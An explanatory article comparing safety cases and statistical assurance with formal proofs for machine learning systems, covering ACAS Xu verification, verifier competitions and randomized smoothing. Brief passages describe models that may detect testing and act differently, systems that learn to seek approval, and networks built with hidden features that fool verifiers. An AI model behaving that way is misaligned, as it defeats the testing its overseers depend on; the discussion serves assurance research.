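# Safety cases and probabilistic assurance for machine learning systems, compared with formal proofs

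## What a safety case claims and what a proof claims

A safety case is a step-by-step argument, based on evidence, that using a system for a particular purpose in a particular setting is safe enough. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear reactors, oil platforms, railways and military aircraft, usually before a decision such as whether to build the system or switch it on, and a reviewer then looks for flaws in the argument. In the past few years, AI developers and governments have begun to adapt the practice to learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by programmers. Safety cases and formal proofs are both called assurance, but they support very different conclusions. A formal proof is a derivation, usually checked by a computer, that an exact mathematical statement called the specification holds in a mathematical model of the system.

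### Where the practice came from

In 1957, a plutonium-producing reactor at Windscale, in the north of England, caught fire. The fire led to Britain's first Nuclear Installations Act and to a nuclear inspectorate (NEI Magazine, *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*). Since the *Nuclear Installations Act 1965*, every nuclear plant has needed a licence before it can run. One standard condition of the licence is an adequate safety case, according to *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002), a short history by an offshore safety official.

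Early safety cases were narratives that described the design and gave the reasons for it. Explicit arguments came later, prompted by the use of computers. John Rushby of the research institute SRI describes this change in a 2015 report on assurance cases, a broader category that includes safety cases. In the late 1970s, Britain was considering switching to an American reactor design whose emergency shutdown system relied on computers. The engineers working on the British safety case realised they had no good way to fit a computer into the narrative, so they began to require an argument explaining how the evidence showed that the design met its goals.

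Other industries mostly adopted safety cases after disasters. British chemical plants had to write safety reports from 1984, after an explosion at the Flixborough chemical works killed 28 people in 1974 and a chemical accident occurred at Seveso in Italy in 1976. The fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 men in 1988, and regulations made in 1992 required safety cases for offshore installations, as HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) records. The Ministry of Defence wrote safety cases into its procurement standard in 1996.

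This came from a change in how the law worked. Older rules specified what a firm had to do, such as drilling rivet holes instead of punching them, while newer ones set a goal and required the firm to show that it had met it. The newer approach suits a technology for which nobody yet knows the right rules, which is one reason *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives for using safety cases on the most capable general-purpose AI systems. It is less clear whether safety cases prevent accidents. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) reviewed six British industries and still called for research into whether the approach works and what it costs. Buhl and colleagues also found little empirical evidence on whether it works, though practitioners mostly think well of the approach.

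### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case has a top-level claim about safety, which the rest of the case supports. *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, gives an example: it is safe to restart a reactor with the graphite in its current condition and run it for a set number of years at normal power. "Safe" and "current condition" are vague, so lower-level claims have to make them precise. One subclaim might be that no graphite brick has a crack wider than some limit, with inspection records as evidence. Together, the subclaims should amount to the claim above them. The argument is the reasoning that connects the levels. Evidence that isn't connected to a claim has no value in the case.

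Rushby writes each step of such an argument in the form "p1 AND p2 AND … AND pn IMPLIES c". In a deductive step, as in a proof, true premises guarantee the conclusion, while in an inductive step they only make it likely. Safety cases have always relied on inductive steps because evidence is incomplete. For example, nobody can test every path through even a moderately large program. Rushby proposes making all the interior steps deductive, so that doubt remains only at the bottom of the argument, where evidence supports the lowest claims. Rushby calls this proposal radical and leaves open whether it is feasible in practice.

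### The parts of a bounded claim

For learned systems, the top-level claim or an important subclaim is usually bounded, meaning that it holds up to a stated probability and under stated conditions. For example, a complete bounded claim about a neural network that reads speed-limit signs for a car has six parts.

- The property is what has to be true of the output. Here, the number that the network reports is the number on the sign.
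- The operating context is the uses, users and surroundings that the claim covers, such as motorways in one country, by day, with a clean lens.
- The perturbation set is the changes to an input under which the claim is still supposed to hold, for instance any change in brightness of up to 20%.
- The adversary model states what an attacker knows, wants and can do. Perhaps the attacker can put stickers on signs and wants the car to speed, but cannot inspect the network.
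- The failure probability is the chance of violating the property, per sign or per hour or per mile.
- The confidence level is how often the statistical method behind the bound would give a correct bound if the test were repeated.

Leaving out any of these makes a claim look stronger than it is. The unit of the failure probability is easy to omit. At a rate of 0.1% per sign, a car that passes 50 signs a day will misread one every 20 days on average, and a fleet of 100,000 such cars will misread about 5,000 a day.

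The perturbation set and the adversary model are a subtler problem, because a researcher can choose them for convenience. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report from a workshop sponsored by the US National Science Foundation, criticizes computer vision researchers for often restricting the attacker to pixel changes of bounded size, when the changes that matter on a road come from rain, fog and people altering the scene. A result about small pixel changes can be correct and still have little bearing on how a system handles fog.

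Buhl and colleagues sketch what the parts might look like for a language model. The context is access for anyone with a free online account. The risk is unacceptable if the model's chance of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is 10⁻⁷ a year or more. The sketch allows for a year of improvements in the tools and prompts around the model, and beyond that the developer must write a new case.

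### The universal guarantee

The claim that a proof supports has a simpler shape. Write f for the system and S for a defined set of inputs. The two forms are then:

> Universal guarantee: for every input x in S, the output f(x) satisfies the specification.

> Bounded claim: with 95% confidence, in context C and against adversary A, the failure probability is at most p.

Because the proof covers every input in S, it holds however often each input occurs, and an attacker who can choose any input in S can't find one that violates the proved property. A failure probability is an average over the context, so it can be tiny even when some inputs cause failures. If one input in a million makes the network fail, 3,000 random tests have about a 0.3% chance of hitting one. An attacker who searches for such an input may be much more likely to find one, so a bound from random sampling gives no assurance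 against an adversary unless the sampling includes the adversary's behaviour.

It would be wrong, though, to treat the universal guarantee as the bounded claim with p set to zero. The guarantee stops at the edge of S. If 2% of the inputs that arrive in real use lie outside S, a perfect proof leaves room for a failure rate of up to 2%, and a bounded claim from tests in real use could be the tighter of the two. The participants in *Science of Safe AI* describe the practical trade in similar terms. Worst-case guarantees are strong but hard to obtain for large systems, and they need assumptions about the environment. Probabilistic guarantees are easier to get for complex systems but can miss rare events, and they depend on an input distribution that may shift. (There are also proofs of weaker statements, such as a proved limit on a probability.)

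### How far clean tests can go

The simplest evidence for a bounded claim is a run of tests with no failures. Let p be the true failure probability per test. If the tests are independent, the chance that all n of them pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. For the upper bound, take the largest p that would still give a clean run at least 5% of the time:

> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the bound is close to 3/n. With 3,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.0998%, or about 0.1%. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, and drug regulators use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. The exact formula also works at other confidence levels, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends this flexibility to clinicians.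 At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes about 4.6, and the bound for the same 3,000 tests rises to 0.15%.

The 95% means that if the true failure probability were above 0.1%, fewer than one in twenty such test runs would finish without a failure. This is different from a 95% chance that the failure probability is 0.1% or lower. To calculate that chance, an assessor has to start with a prior, a view held before testing about which failure probabilities are plausible. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes a cautious method in which the assessor commits to only a few beliefs and then computes the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with them would give.

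The sketch by Buhl and colleagues uses a catastrophe probability of 10⁻⁷ a year. Supporting that figure by testing would take about 30 million system-years without a catastrophe. No developer can run that test, so a claim of such a low probability has to rest mostly on argument.

The derivation also assumes three things, and each can fail for a learned system.

The first assumption is that the tests are independent. Suppose the 3,000 tests are really 30 questions, each worded 100 ways, and a model that passes one wording always passes the rest. Then there are only 30 independent tests, and the bound is about 9.5%, nearly a hundred times the bound for 3,000 independent tests. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that ignoring even slight correlation between failures can, in the worst case, yield "dangerously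 optimistic reliability claims".

The tests must also come from the same distribution as real use, which reliability engineers call the operational profile. They can estimate this profile for a reactor's shutdown system from the physics of the plant, but the profile of a public chatbot changes with current events. Unlike older software, a model may also have evaluation awareness, the ability to tell that it is being tested, and so may behave differently in the test even when the questions are typical.

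The system must also stay the same. After a failed test, developers can fix the fault, discard the old results and restart the count. It is more conservative to keep the failure in the record and assume that the fix changed nothing, as Littlewood and Wright showed in 1997 (recounted in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, 2025). One failure in 3,000 tests raises the 95% bound from 0.1% to about 0.16%. Retraining a model is a much larger change than a typical software fix, and strictly speaking, it resets the count to zero.

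### Doubt about the argument

None of these assumptions appears in the resulting number. The statement "at most 0.1%, with 95% confidence" is part of the claim. Confidence in the argument is a separate matter of how far to believe that the tests were independent, the context was right and nobody forgot a hazard. In *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future*, a talk from the British safety consultancy Adelard, Stroud (2026) asks both how confident you are in the system and how dependable your claim about it is.

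The second kind of doubt can easily outweigh the first. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that the argument for the 0.1% bound holds, and has no idea what the failure probability is if it doesn't. In the worst case, the chance of failure on the next use is then 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 1, or a little over 5%. Making the test a hundred times longer would hardly change that figure. Even if the system fails only 10% of the time when the argument doesn't hold, the chance of failure is still about 0.6%, and most of that comes from doubt about the argument.

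The standard example is the Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 when leaking fuel met a hot pipe, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case that declared it safe. Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry into the disaster, recounts in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that the manufacturers wrote the case for several hundred thousand pounds without involving the engineers at the aircraft's base. They had not properly dealt with 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, and the case never addressed the lack of fire suppression in the bay where the fire began. Haddon-Cave still regards safety cases as invaluable, but wanted them renamed "risk cases" so that their writers would stop assuming that the system was safe.

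Rushby's remedy is to search for defeaters, which are specific doubts that would undermine part of the case if upheld. Reviewers with different points of view propose them, and the argument has to survive each one. Failed attacks can also count as evidence, but the UK AI Security Institute points out in *Safety cases at AISI* (2024) that someone has to show that the red team, the people hired to break the safeguards, was skilled enough and had good reason to try.

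A proof has the same problem. Even when the derivation is beyond doubt, the specification may omit something important, or the mathematical model may leave out part of the machine.

### Why alignment is hard to specify

The specification "the program never divides by zero" requires that the divisor is not zero whenever execution reaches a division, on any input. This condition refers only to the program's own states, which are defined by the programming language. There is therefore no dispute over what would count as a violation, though proving that none can occur may be hard.

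Alignment is the property that an AI system pursues the aims its developers and users intend. Almost every word in that sentence needs a definition that nobody has. Intentions are in people's heads, are often incomplete, and conflict with one another. The consequences people care about happen outside the program, so the specification would have to describe the world as well as the code. Those consequences also depend on circumstances. Participants in the *Science of Safe AI* workshop observed that a robot spilling water in a laboratory does less harm than the same robot spilling it in the home of someone who needs assistance. Their definitions of safety ranged from "an autonomous car never drives above the speed limit", which could go into a theorem prover almost as written, to "bad things do not happen".

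The word "pursues" raises a further problem. Two systems can give identical outputs on every test so far, one because it has the intended aim and the other because it has learned that those outputs get it approved. A specification of outputs cannot distinguish them on those tests. A specification could instead cover the internal computation, but its writer would then have to define which patterns of numbers in a network amount to having an aim.

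Statistical testing needs only a judge who can label each output acceptable or unacceptable, not a formula for the property. The zero-failure bound then applies to the rate of outputs the judge would label unacceptable. This is why testing can support bounded claims about fuzzy properties such as "harmful" when proofs are not available. But if the judge misses one harmful answer in ten, 3,000 clean verdicts bound only the rate of harmful answers the judge would notice, and the true rate could be higher.

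## Proofs about a small neural network that advises aircraft

The best-known formal proofs about a learned system concern ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It uses the position and speed of another aircraft nearby to advise its own aircraft whether to turn. The original design looks up the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot of memory for certified aircraft hardware, so engineers trained neural networks that could replace the table and fit in under 3 megabytes. Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network accepts a continuous range of inputs, so it could still give bad advice for an input between any two simulated ones. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked ten properties of the prototype networks with a verifier, a program that tries either to prove a property of a network or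 to find an input that violates it.

### The networks and two of their properties

Seven quantities describe an encounter. Five are inputs to a network: the distance ρ to the intruder, the angle θ to it, its heading ψ relative to the aircraft's own, and the two speeds, v_own and v_int. The other two are the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, for which the designers chose nine values, and the previous advice, which has five possible values. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of these last two quantities. Each network has 300 units across six hidden layers and about 13,000 parameters, the numbers set by training.

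The output is five scores: one for "clear of conflict" and one each for a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. Here are two of the ten properties, with distances in feet, speeds in feet per second and angles in radians:

> Property 1: if ρ ≥ 55,947.691, v_own ≥ 1,145 and v_int ≤ 60, then the score for "clear" is at most 1,500.

> Property 3: if 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960, then the score for "clear" is not the lowest.

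In words, property 1 is that "clear" gets a good score when the intruder is far away and much slower. Property 3 is that the advice is never "clear" when the intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. At those speeds the two aircraft would close the distance between them in less than a second, so property 3 covers a very small part of the network's task.

### Splitting a network into linear cases

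Each unit computes a weighted sum z of the values in the layer before it and outputs max(0, z). This function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The weighted sums are linear equations, and the conditions in the properties are linear inequalities. A standard algorithm, the simplex method, can usually tell quickly whether a set of linear constraints has a solution. The ReLU itself is not linear, but each of its two cases is:

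> Active: z ≥ 0, and the output is z.

> Inactive: z ≤ 0, and the output is 0.

To prove a property, the verifier searches for a counterexample, which is an input that meets the "if" part and breaks the "then" part. If no combination of cases contains one, the property holds for every input.

A network with two units is small enough to do by hand. It has one input x between −1 and 1. The first unit receives x, the second receives −x, and the output y is their sum:

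> y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

Suppose the property is that y never exceeds 1.5. Each unit can output at most 1, so a quick estimate gives y ≤ 2, which is too loose. Splitting gives four cases:

- Both units active: x ≥ 0 and −x ≥ 0, so x = 0 and y = 0.
- Only the first active: x ≥ 0 and y = x, so y ≤ 1.
- Only the second active: x ≤ 0 and y = −x, so y ≤ 1.
- Both inactive: x = 0 again, and y = 0.

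No case allows y > 1.5, which proves the property for infinitely many inputs. If the limit were 0.5, the second case would have solutions such as x = 0.8, and the verifier would report one as a counterexample.

A network with n ReLU units has up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive units, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Katz and colleagues proved that the general verification problem is NP-complete by showing how to turn any logic puzzle of a standard type into a question about a ReLU network. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore also solve all those puzzles quickly, which no known algorithm can do.

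Practical verifiers are designed to avoid most of the splits. In the example, if the first unit is active, then x ≥ 0, which forces the second unit's output to 0, so one split settles both units. Reluplex tightens bounds in this way throughout its search. It also lets a unit's input and output be temporarily inconsistent, repairs the mismatch later, and splits on the unit only after five repairs. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about a tenth of the units often settled all the others.

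### What Reluplex proved

| Property | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: "clear" scores at most 1,500 | 41 networks proved, 4 timed out | 110 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear" never has the worst score | 1 proved, 35 counterexamples | 23 |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 proved | 7.8 |
| 4. Slower intruder ahead, flying the same way: never "clear" | 42 proved | 3.5 |
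| 5. Near intruder from the left: "strong right" | 1 proved | 5.4 |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear" | 1 proved | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 timed out | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 counterexample | 11 |
| 9. Near intruder after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 proved | 28 |
| 10. Distant intruder, different network: "clear" | 1 proved | 5.5 |

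Of 171 checks, 130 ended in a proof, 36 in a counterexample and 5 in a timeout. The finished checks took about ten days of computing.

The counterexamples to property 8 showed that the network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had also shown this fault, and the plan was to retrain the network. The counterexamples to property 2 showed that the networks tended to repeat the previous advice even when the intruder was far away. Katz and colleagues report that this behavior was later judged acceptable, so the fault was in the specification, not the networks.

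Verifiers have since become far faster. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results for seven tools on a slightly larger set of 186 ACAS Xu checks, with a limit of 116 seconds per check. Three tools solved all of them, proving the property in 139 checks and finding counterexamples in the other 47.

### What the proofs leave out

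Even a complete set of results covers only the properties that somebody wrote down. Six of the ten properties each concern a single network. None of the ten rules out advice that alternates between left and right from one second to the next, because each property is about one set of inputs at a time.

The inputs are also sensor readings, and the proofs don't check whether they are accurate. Suppose the intruder is 1,700 feet away and a faulty sensor reports 2,000. Property 3 covers the real situation but not the reported input, so its proof doesn't restrict the advice. The proofs also don't cover the software that picks one of the 45 networks, the autopilot that carries out the turn, or the other aircraft's response.

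Most importantly, the ten properties do not include a guarantee that the aircraft avoid each other. Katz and colleagues left that for later work. It requires a model of how the aircraft move, in which each piece of advice changes the network's next inputs. Sasaki and colleagues, reporting on a separate 2026 competition for control systems that contain neural networks, distinguish this closed-loop behaviour from the open-loop properties that VNN-COMP checks.

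### Rounding

The proofs are about a network that computes with real numbers, but computers usually use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. This difference causes problems in two places.

The first is the verifier. Exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower than floating point, so Reluplex uses floating point, measures the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and restores its equations if the error is too large. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness, meaning that everything the verifier reports as proved is true. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used floating-point error to find inputs that broke a verifier's robustness claims.

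Even if a verifier's arithmetic is exact, the deployed network still rounds its calculations. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give an example in which the order of the arithmetic changes the result. In the common double-precision format, with rounding downwards, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ comes to 0 because the format cannot represent 2⁵³ + 1, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 comes to 1. Graphics chips can add numbers in a different order from run to run, so the same network can give different outputs on the same input. Szász and colleagues built networks with a hidden feature that detects the order or precision of the arithmetic and then changes the network's answers. Every verifier they tested failed to detect it. An attacker would have to design such a network deliberately, so this is mainly a reason to distrust proofs about networks from untrusted suppliers. Szász and colleagues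 mention fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding error can have a known limit, as a possible remedy.

Ordinary networks have a milder version of this problem. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 rules, under which a counterexample that misses by no more than 0.0001 in the output still earns full points but cannot overturn another tool's proof.

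### How far verification has come

VNN-COMP has run every year since 2020. The strongest tools now use a more refined form of the quick estimate that gave y ≤ 2 above. They compute linear upper and lower bounds for every unit, layer by layer, on a graphics chip, and split the problem into cases only where the bounds are too loose.

The largest network in the competition is VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. In 2025 the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled all 18 problems for VGGNet16, proving 17 and finding a counterexample to the other. Each proof covers only small changes to one image, sometimes to a single pixel, so it is much narrower than a proof of property 1, which covers a region of possible encounters.

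A network's size is also a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. The competition includes two small vision transformers, which share their basic architecture with language models and have about 70,000 parameters each. The best tool proved 125 of their 200 problems in 2025, and no tool proved or disproved the rest. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed these problems, had removed the easiest ones beforehand. Transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU, such as the softmax function, which turns scores into proportions that add up to 1.

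The network in the competition that comes closest to handling language is a classifier with about 4,000 parameters. It sorts sentences, for example by whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the proofs cover only the classifier that takes those numbers as input. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 problems, finding counterexamples for 647 of them.

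Language models with published sizes now reach a trillion parameters, about 7,000 times as many as VGGNet16. Faster verifiers may be able to handle larger networks, but they would still need a specification to check against, and nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer.

A "proof" from these tools is usually just a verdict, whereas proofs of ordinary software often come with a derivation that a small independent program can check. One set of problems in 2025 was designed to contain hidden counterexamples, yet two tools reported proofs for 12 and 18 of them. Another tool, NNV, includes a statistical method for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. It reported 190 proofs on a set of 200 image problems, more than any other tool, but 19 of them counted as wrong once the organizers allowed for tiny rounding differences in the counterexamples. The developers of the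 verifier that placed second in 2026 wrote it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. Kaulen and colleagues eventually want to require proofs that others can check, which would make it matter much less who or what wrote the verifier.

### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

General-purpose verifiers treat a network as a large set of equations and make no use of what it has learned. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried using that knowledge in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's parameters what procedure it carries out.

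Researchers trained 151 very small transformers to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. The goal was to prove a minimum accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs. This combines the two forms of claim, because it is a proof about an average, which allows some failures.

The networks give more weight, or attention, to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and then copy the number with the most attention to the output. Gross and colleagues used this description to write proofs of different lengths, measuring length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to compute the bound.

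| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also treat smaller numbers as a group and assume the worst | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof relies on a mathematical property of attention in a one-layer network. If the network is right on certain simpler inputs built from the same numbers, it must be right on the original input too. This makes the proof about four million times shorter than running every input, but lowers the proven bound on accuracy by just under five percentage points. The third proof is another 16 times shorter and lowers the bound by 25 more points. Shorter proofs replace skipped calculations with worst-case assumptions, which lowers the bound even though the network's accuracy hasn't changed.

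How much it falls depends on how good the explanation is. Some of the proofs replace the network's attention scores with a simple approximation in which only the size of each number matters. Among proofs of the same type and length, the bound was tighter for networks that the approximation fitted better. The tightness of the bound can therefore be used to test an explanation.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used it in this way. Its networks had learned to combine elements of a group, such as the ways of rearranging four objects. A new explanation of these networks gave shorter proofs of tighter bounds than earlier explanations did. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extended the approach to the layers of ReLU units that most transformers contain, which Gross and colleagues had left out. Earlier researchers could describe what these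 layers compute in networks that add numbers as on a clock face, but not how they compute it.

For a network this small, sampling gives a tighter bound than the shorter proofs. If a network made two mistakes on 3,000 random inputs, the 95% upper bound on its failure probability would be about 0.2%, compared with 4.7% from the second proof. The proof's bound, however, does not depend on which inputs happened to be sampled.

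Larger networks pose a harder problem, which Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless noise. An explanation never accounts for every parameter, and the remainder looks like random noise. The small errors from this noise largely cancel out in practice, but without a reason to rule out the worst case, a proof has to allow for all of them adding up. When Gross and colleagues approximated each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the accuracy bound became trivial. That network had one layer, and errors can compound further with each layer added. The researchers suggest that future work might replace the worst case with an estimate of the typical case, which would no longer be a guarantee.

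## Certificates that hold for input changes up to a stated size

Verifiers such as Reluplex struggle with large networks because they have to follow the network's calculations. Randomized smoothing uses only the network's outputs on many noisy copies of an input. It takes the most common output as the answer and uses how often that output occurs to calculate the certified radius, which is how far the input can be changed without changing the answer.

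Randomized smoothing is a response to adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly and deliberately to make a classifier give the wrong label. Many earlier defences seemed to work until someone designed a stronger attack. Lecuyer and colleagues then proposed smoothing as a defence with a provable guarantee, and *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) found the largest radius that can be certified from the votes alone.

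### Voting on noisy copies

Call the original network f. It takes an image x and assigns it to a class. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f picks most often under random noise:

> g(x) = the class c with the highest probability that f(x + ε) = c, where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

The notation N(0, σ²I) means that every pixel value gets its own independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them:

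1. Run f on a small number of noisy copies, such as 100, and take the most common answer as the candidate class A.
2. Run f on a much larger fresh set, such as 100,000, and count the votes for A.
3. From the count, calculate a lower bound on p_A, the true probability of A, at a confidence level such as 99.9%.
4. If the bound is above one half, report A and a radius. Otherwise, abstain.

The radius comes from a theorem. Let p_A be the probability of the top class, or a lower bound on it, and p_B the probability of the runner-up, or an upper bound on it. Then g gives the answer A for every image closer to x than

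> R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a fraction p of the area to its left, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. In practice the algorithm sets p_B to 1 − p_A, because all the other votes could go to a single other class, and the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

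More votes allow a larger radius, even when the share for A stays the same. If 91 of 100 copies vote for A, the lower bound on A's true share at 99.9% confidence is about 0.79 and the radius is 0.40. If 9,100 of 10,000 do, the bound is about 0.90 and the radius is 0.64. Even a unanimous vote gives a limited radius because, as with tests that find no failures, a finite sample can't rule out a small rate of disagreement. After 100,000 votes for A and none against, the true rate could still be about 0.007%, which caps the radius at about 3.8σ.

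### Why the radius holds

If an attacker shifts the input x by δ, the distribution of noisy copies shifts with it. When δ is small compared with the noise's standard deviation σ, the old and new distributions mostly overlap, so the share of copies that the classifier f assigns to each class can't change much.

To make this exact, the proof looks for the least favourable f. Of all the classifiers that answer A on 90% of the original cloud, which one answers A least often on the shifted cloud? An argument similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result about telling two distributions apart, gives the answer. The worst f divides the space with a flat boundary at right angles to δ and answers A only on the side away from the shift. Its share of votes for A after the shift is

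> Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

where ‖δ‖ is the length of δ. In the example, a shift of 0.5 leaves A with 61% of the votes, and a shift of 0.64 leaves it with exactly half. Every other f does at least as well. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the votes alone cannot justify a larger radius, because for any longer shift there is some f with the same vote probabilities whose smoothed answer changes.

The guarantee covers only g, not f, so using it requires a vote for every prediction. The network f also has to recognize very noisy images. In a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, noise with σ = 0.5 moves the image a distance of about 194, which is about 300 times the radius in the example. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained f on noisy images, and the more noise they used, the less accurate g was on clean images.

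### Certified accuracy since 2019

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Cohen and colleagues measured it on 500 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They used 100,000 noisy copies of each image and a confidence level of 99.9%, and certifying one image took 110 seconds. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 49%, compared with 67% ordinary accuracy for the same classifier.

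Later work has superseded that result. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues put a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, in front of an ordinary classifier. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) then trained the classifier on cases where the denoiser's mistakes confuse it.

| Radius | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 |
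|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 68% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 59% | 64% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 39% | 40% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 22% | 29% |

Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 images, with 10,000 noisy copies of each, so the 74% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. That is too wide to be sure of the gain over the 2022 result, though the gain over the 2019 result is clear.

Some networks provide a radius without any sampling. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds networks whose output can never change by more than the input does, so the top score's lead over the others gives a radius directly. Its largest model, with 2 billion parameters, has a certified accuracy of 22.4% at radius 1, compared with 64% for the best smoothed classifier in the table. Accepting a 0.1% chance of error therefore allows much higher certified accuracy, but it requires thousands of runs per image.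 *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of those runs with a calculation on a simplified approximation of the network. This is up to 494 times faster on small devices, but the certificate also depends on how well the approximation fits.

### The universal part and the statistical part

Take the certificate "g labels this image a stop sign after any change shorter than 0.64, with 99.9% confidence". It covers every change within the radius, including those that nobody has thought of, and the attacker's skill makes no difference. The 99.9% refers only to luck in drawing the noise: the procedure reports too large a radius at most once in a thousand runs. (Across a million certified images, that could still be 1,000 mistakes.)

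The assumptions that often fail in ordinary testing hold here almost by construction. The certifier draws the noise, so the samples are independent and come from the right distribution. The network also stays the same throughout.

The certificate gives no assurance beyond the radius, and it doesn't show that the label is right. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a classifier that ignores its input and returns the same class 75% of the time, yet would get a certificate for every image. An image that an attacker has already altered can also get a certificate for the wrong label.

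This is less of a problem on a test set, where the labels are known. If certified accuracy at radius 0.5 is 74%, an attacker limited to changes of that size cannot push the smoothed classifier's accuracy on those images below 74%, apart from a small chance of sampling error. This figure is an average over the test set, so it applies in real use only if the images there are similar. Cohen and colleagues also point out that an attacker working within the radius may be able to make the deployed system abstain, because that system also estimates the vote from samples. Repeated abstentions can be unsafe, for example when a car needs to read road signs.

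### Do small pixel changes matter?

The radius is a straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, which range from 0 to 1. Cohen and colleagues explain that a change of length 1 could alter one pixel by 255 brightness steps, 100 pixels by 25 steps each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each.

The allowance is tiny when spread over a whole photograph. Brightening every value in a 224 × 224 image by one step out of 255 is a change of length about 1.5, more than twice the radius in the example, so the certificate doesn't cover it even though nobody would notice it. A 20% change in brightness, like the one in the earlier speed-limit example, has a length of about 39 if the image is mid-grey. The classifier may well cope with both changes, but showing that would require another method.

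Cullen and colleagues add that these certificates also tend not to cover rotating or shifting an image. They worry that certificates will become "security theater", because users will take "certified" to mean that the system is secure and neglect other protections. Attackers can also use published radii to guide their search, so Cullen and colleagues want to restrict access to the radii.

*Is Certifying ℓₚ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends research on certifying robustness to changes measured by ℓₚ distances, a family that includes straight-line distance. It argues that resistance to small changes is a minimum requirement for security-critical uses, and that certification ends the cycle in which each defence lasts only until the next attack. This is a good reason to distrust a classifier that fails at small radii, but not to trust one that succeeds.

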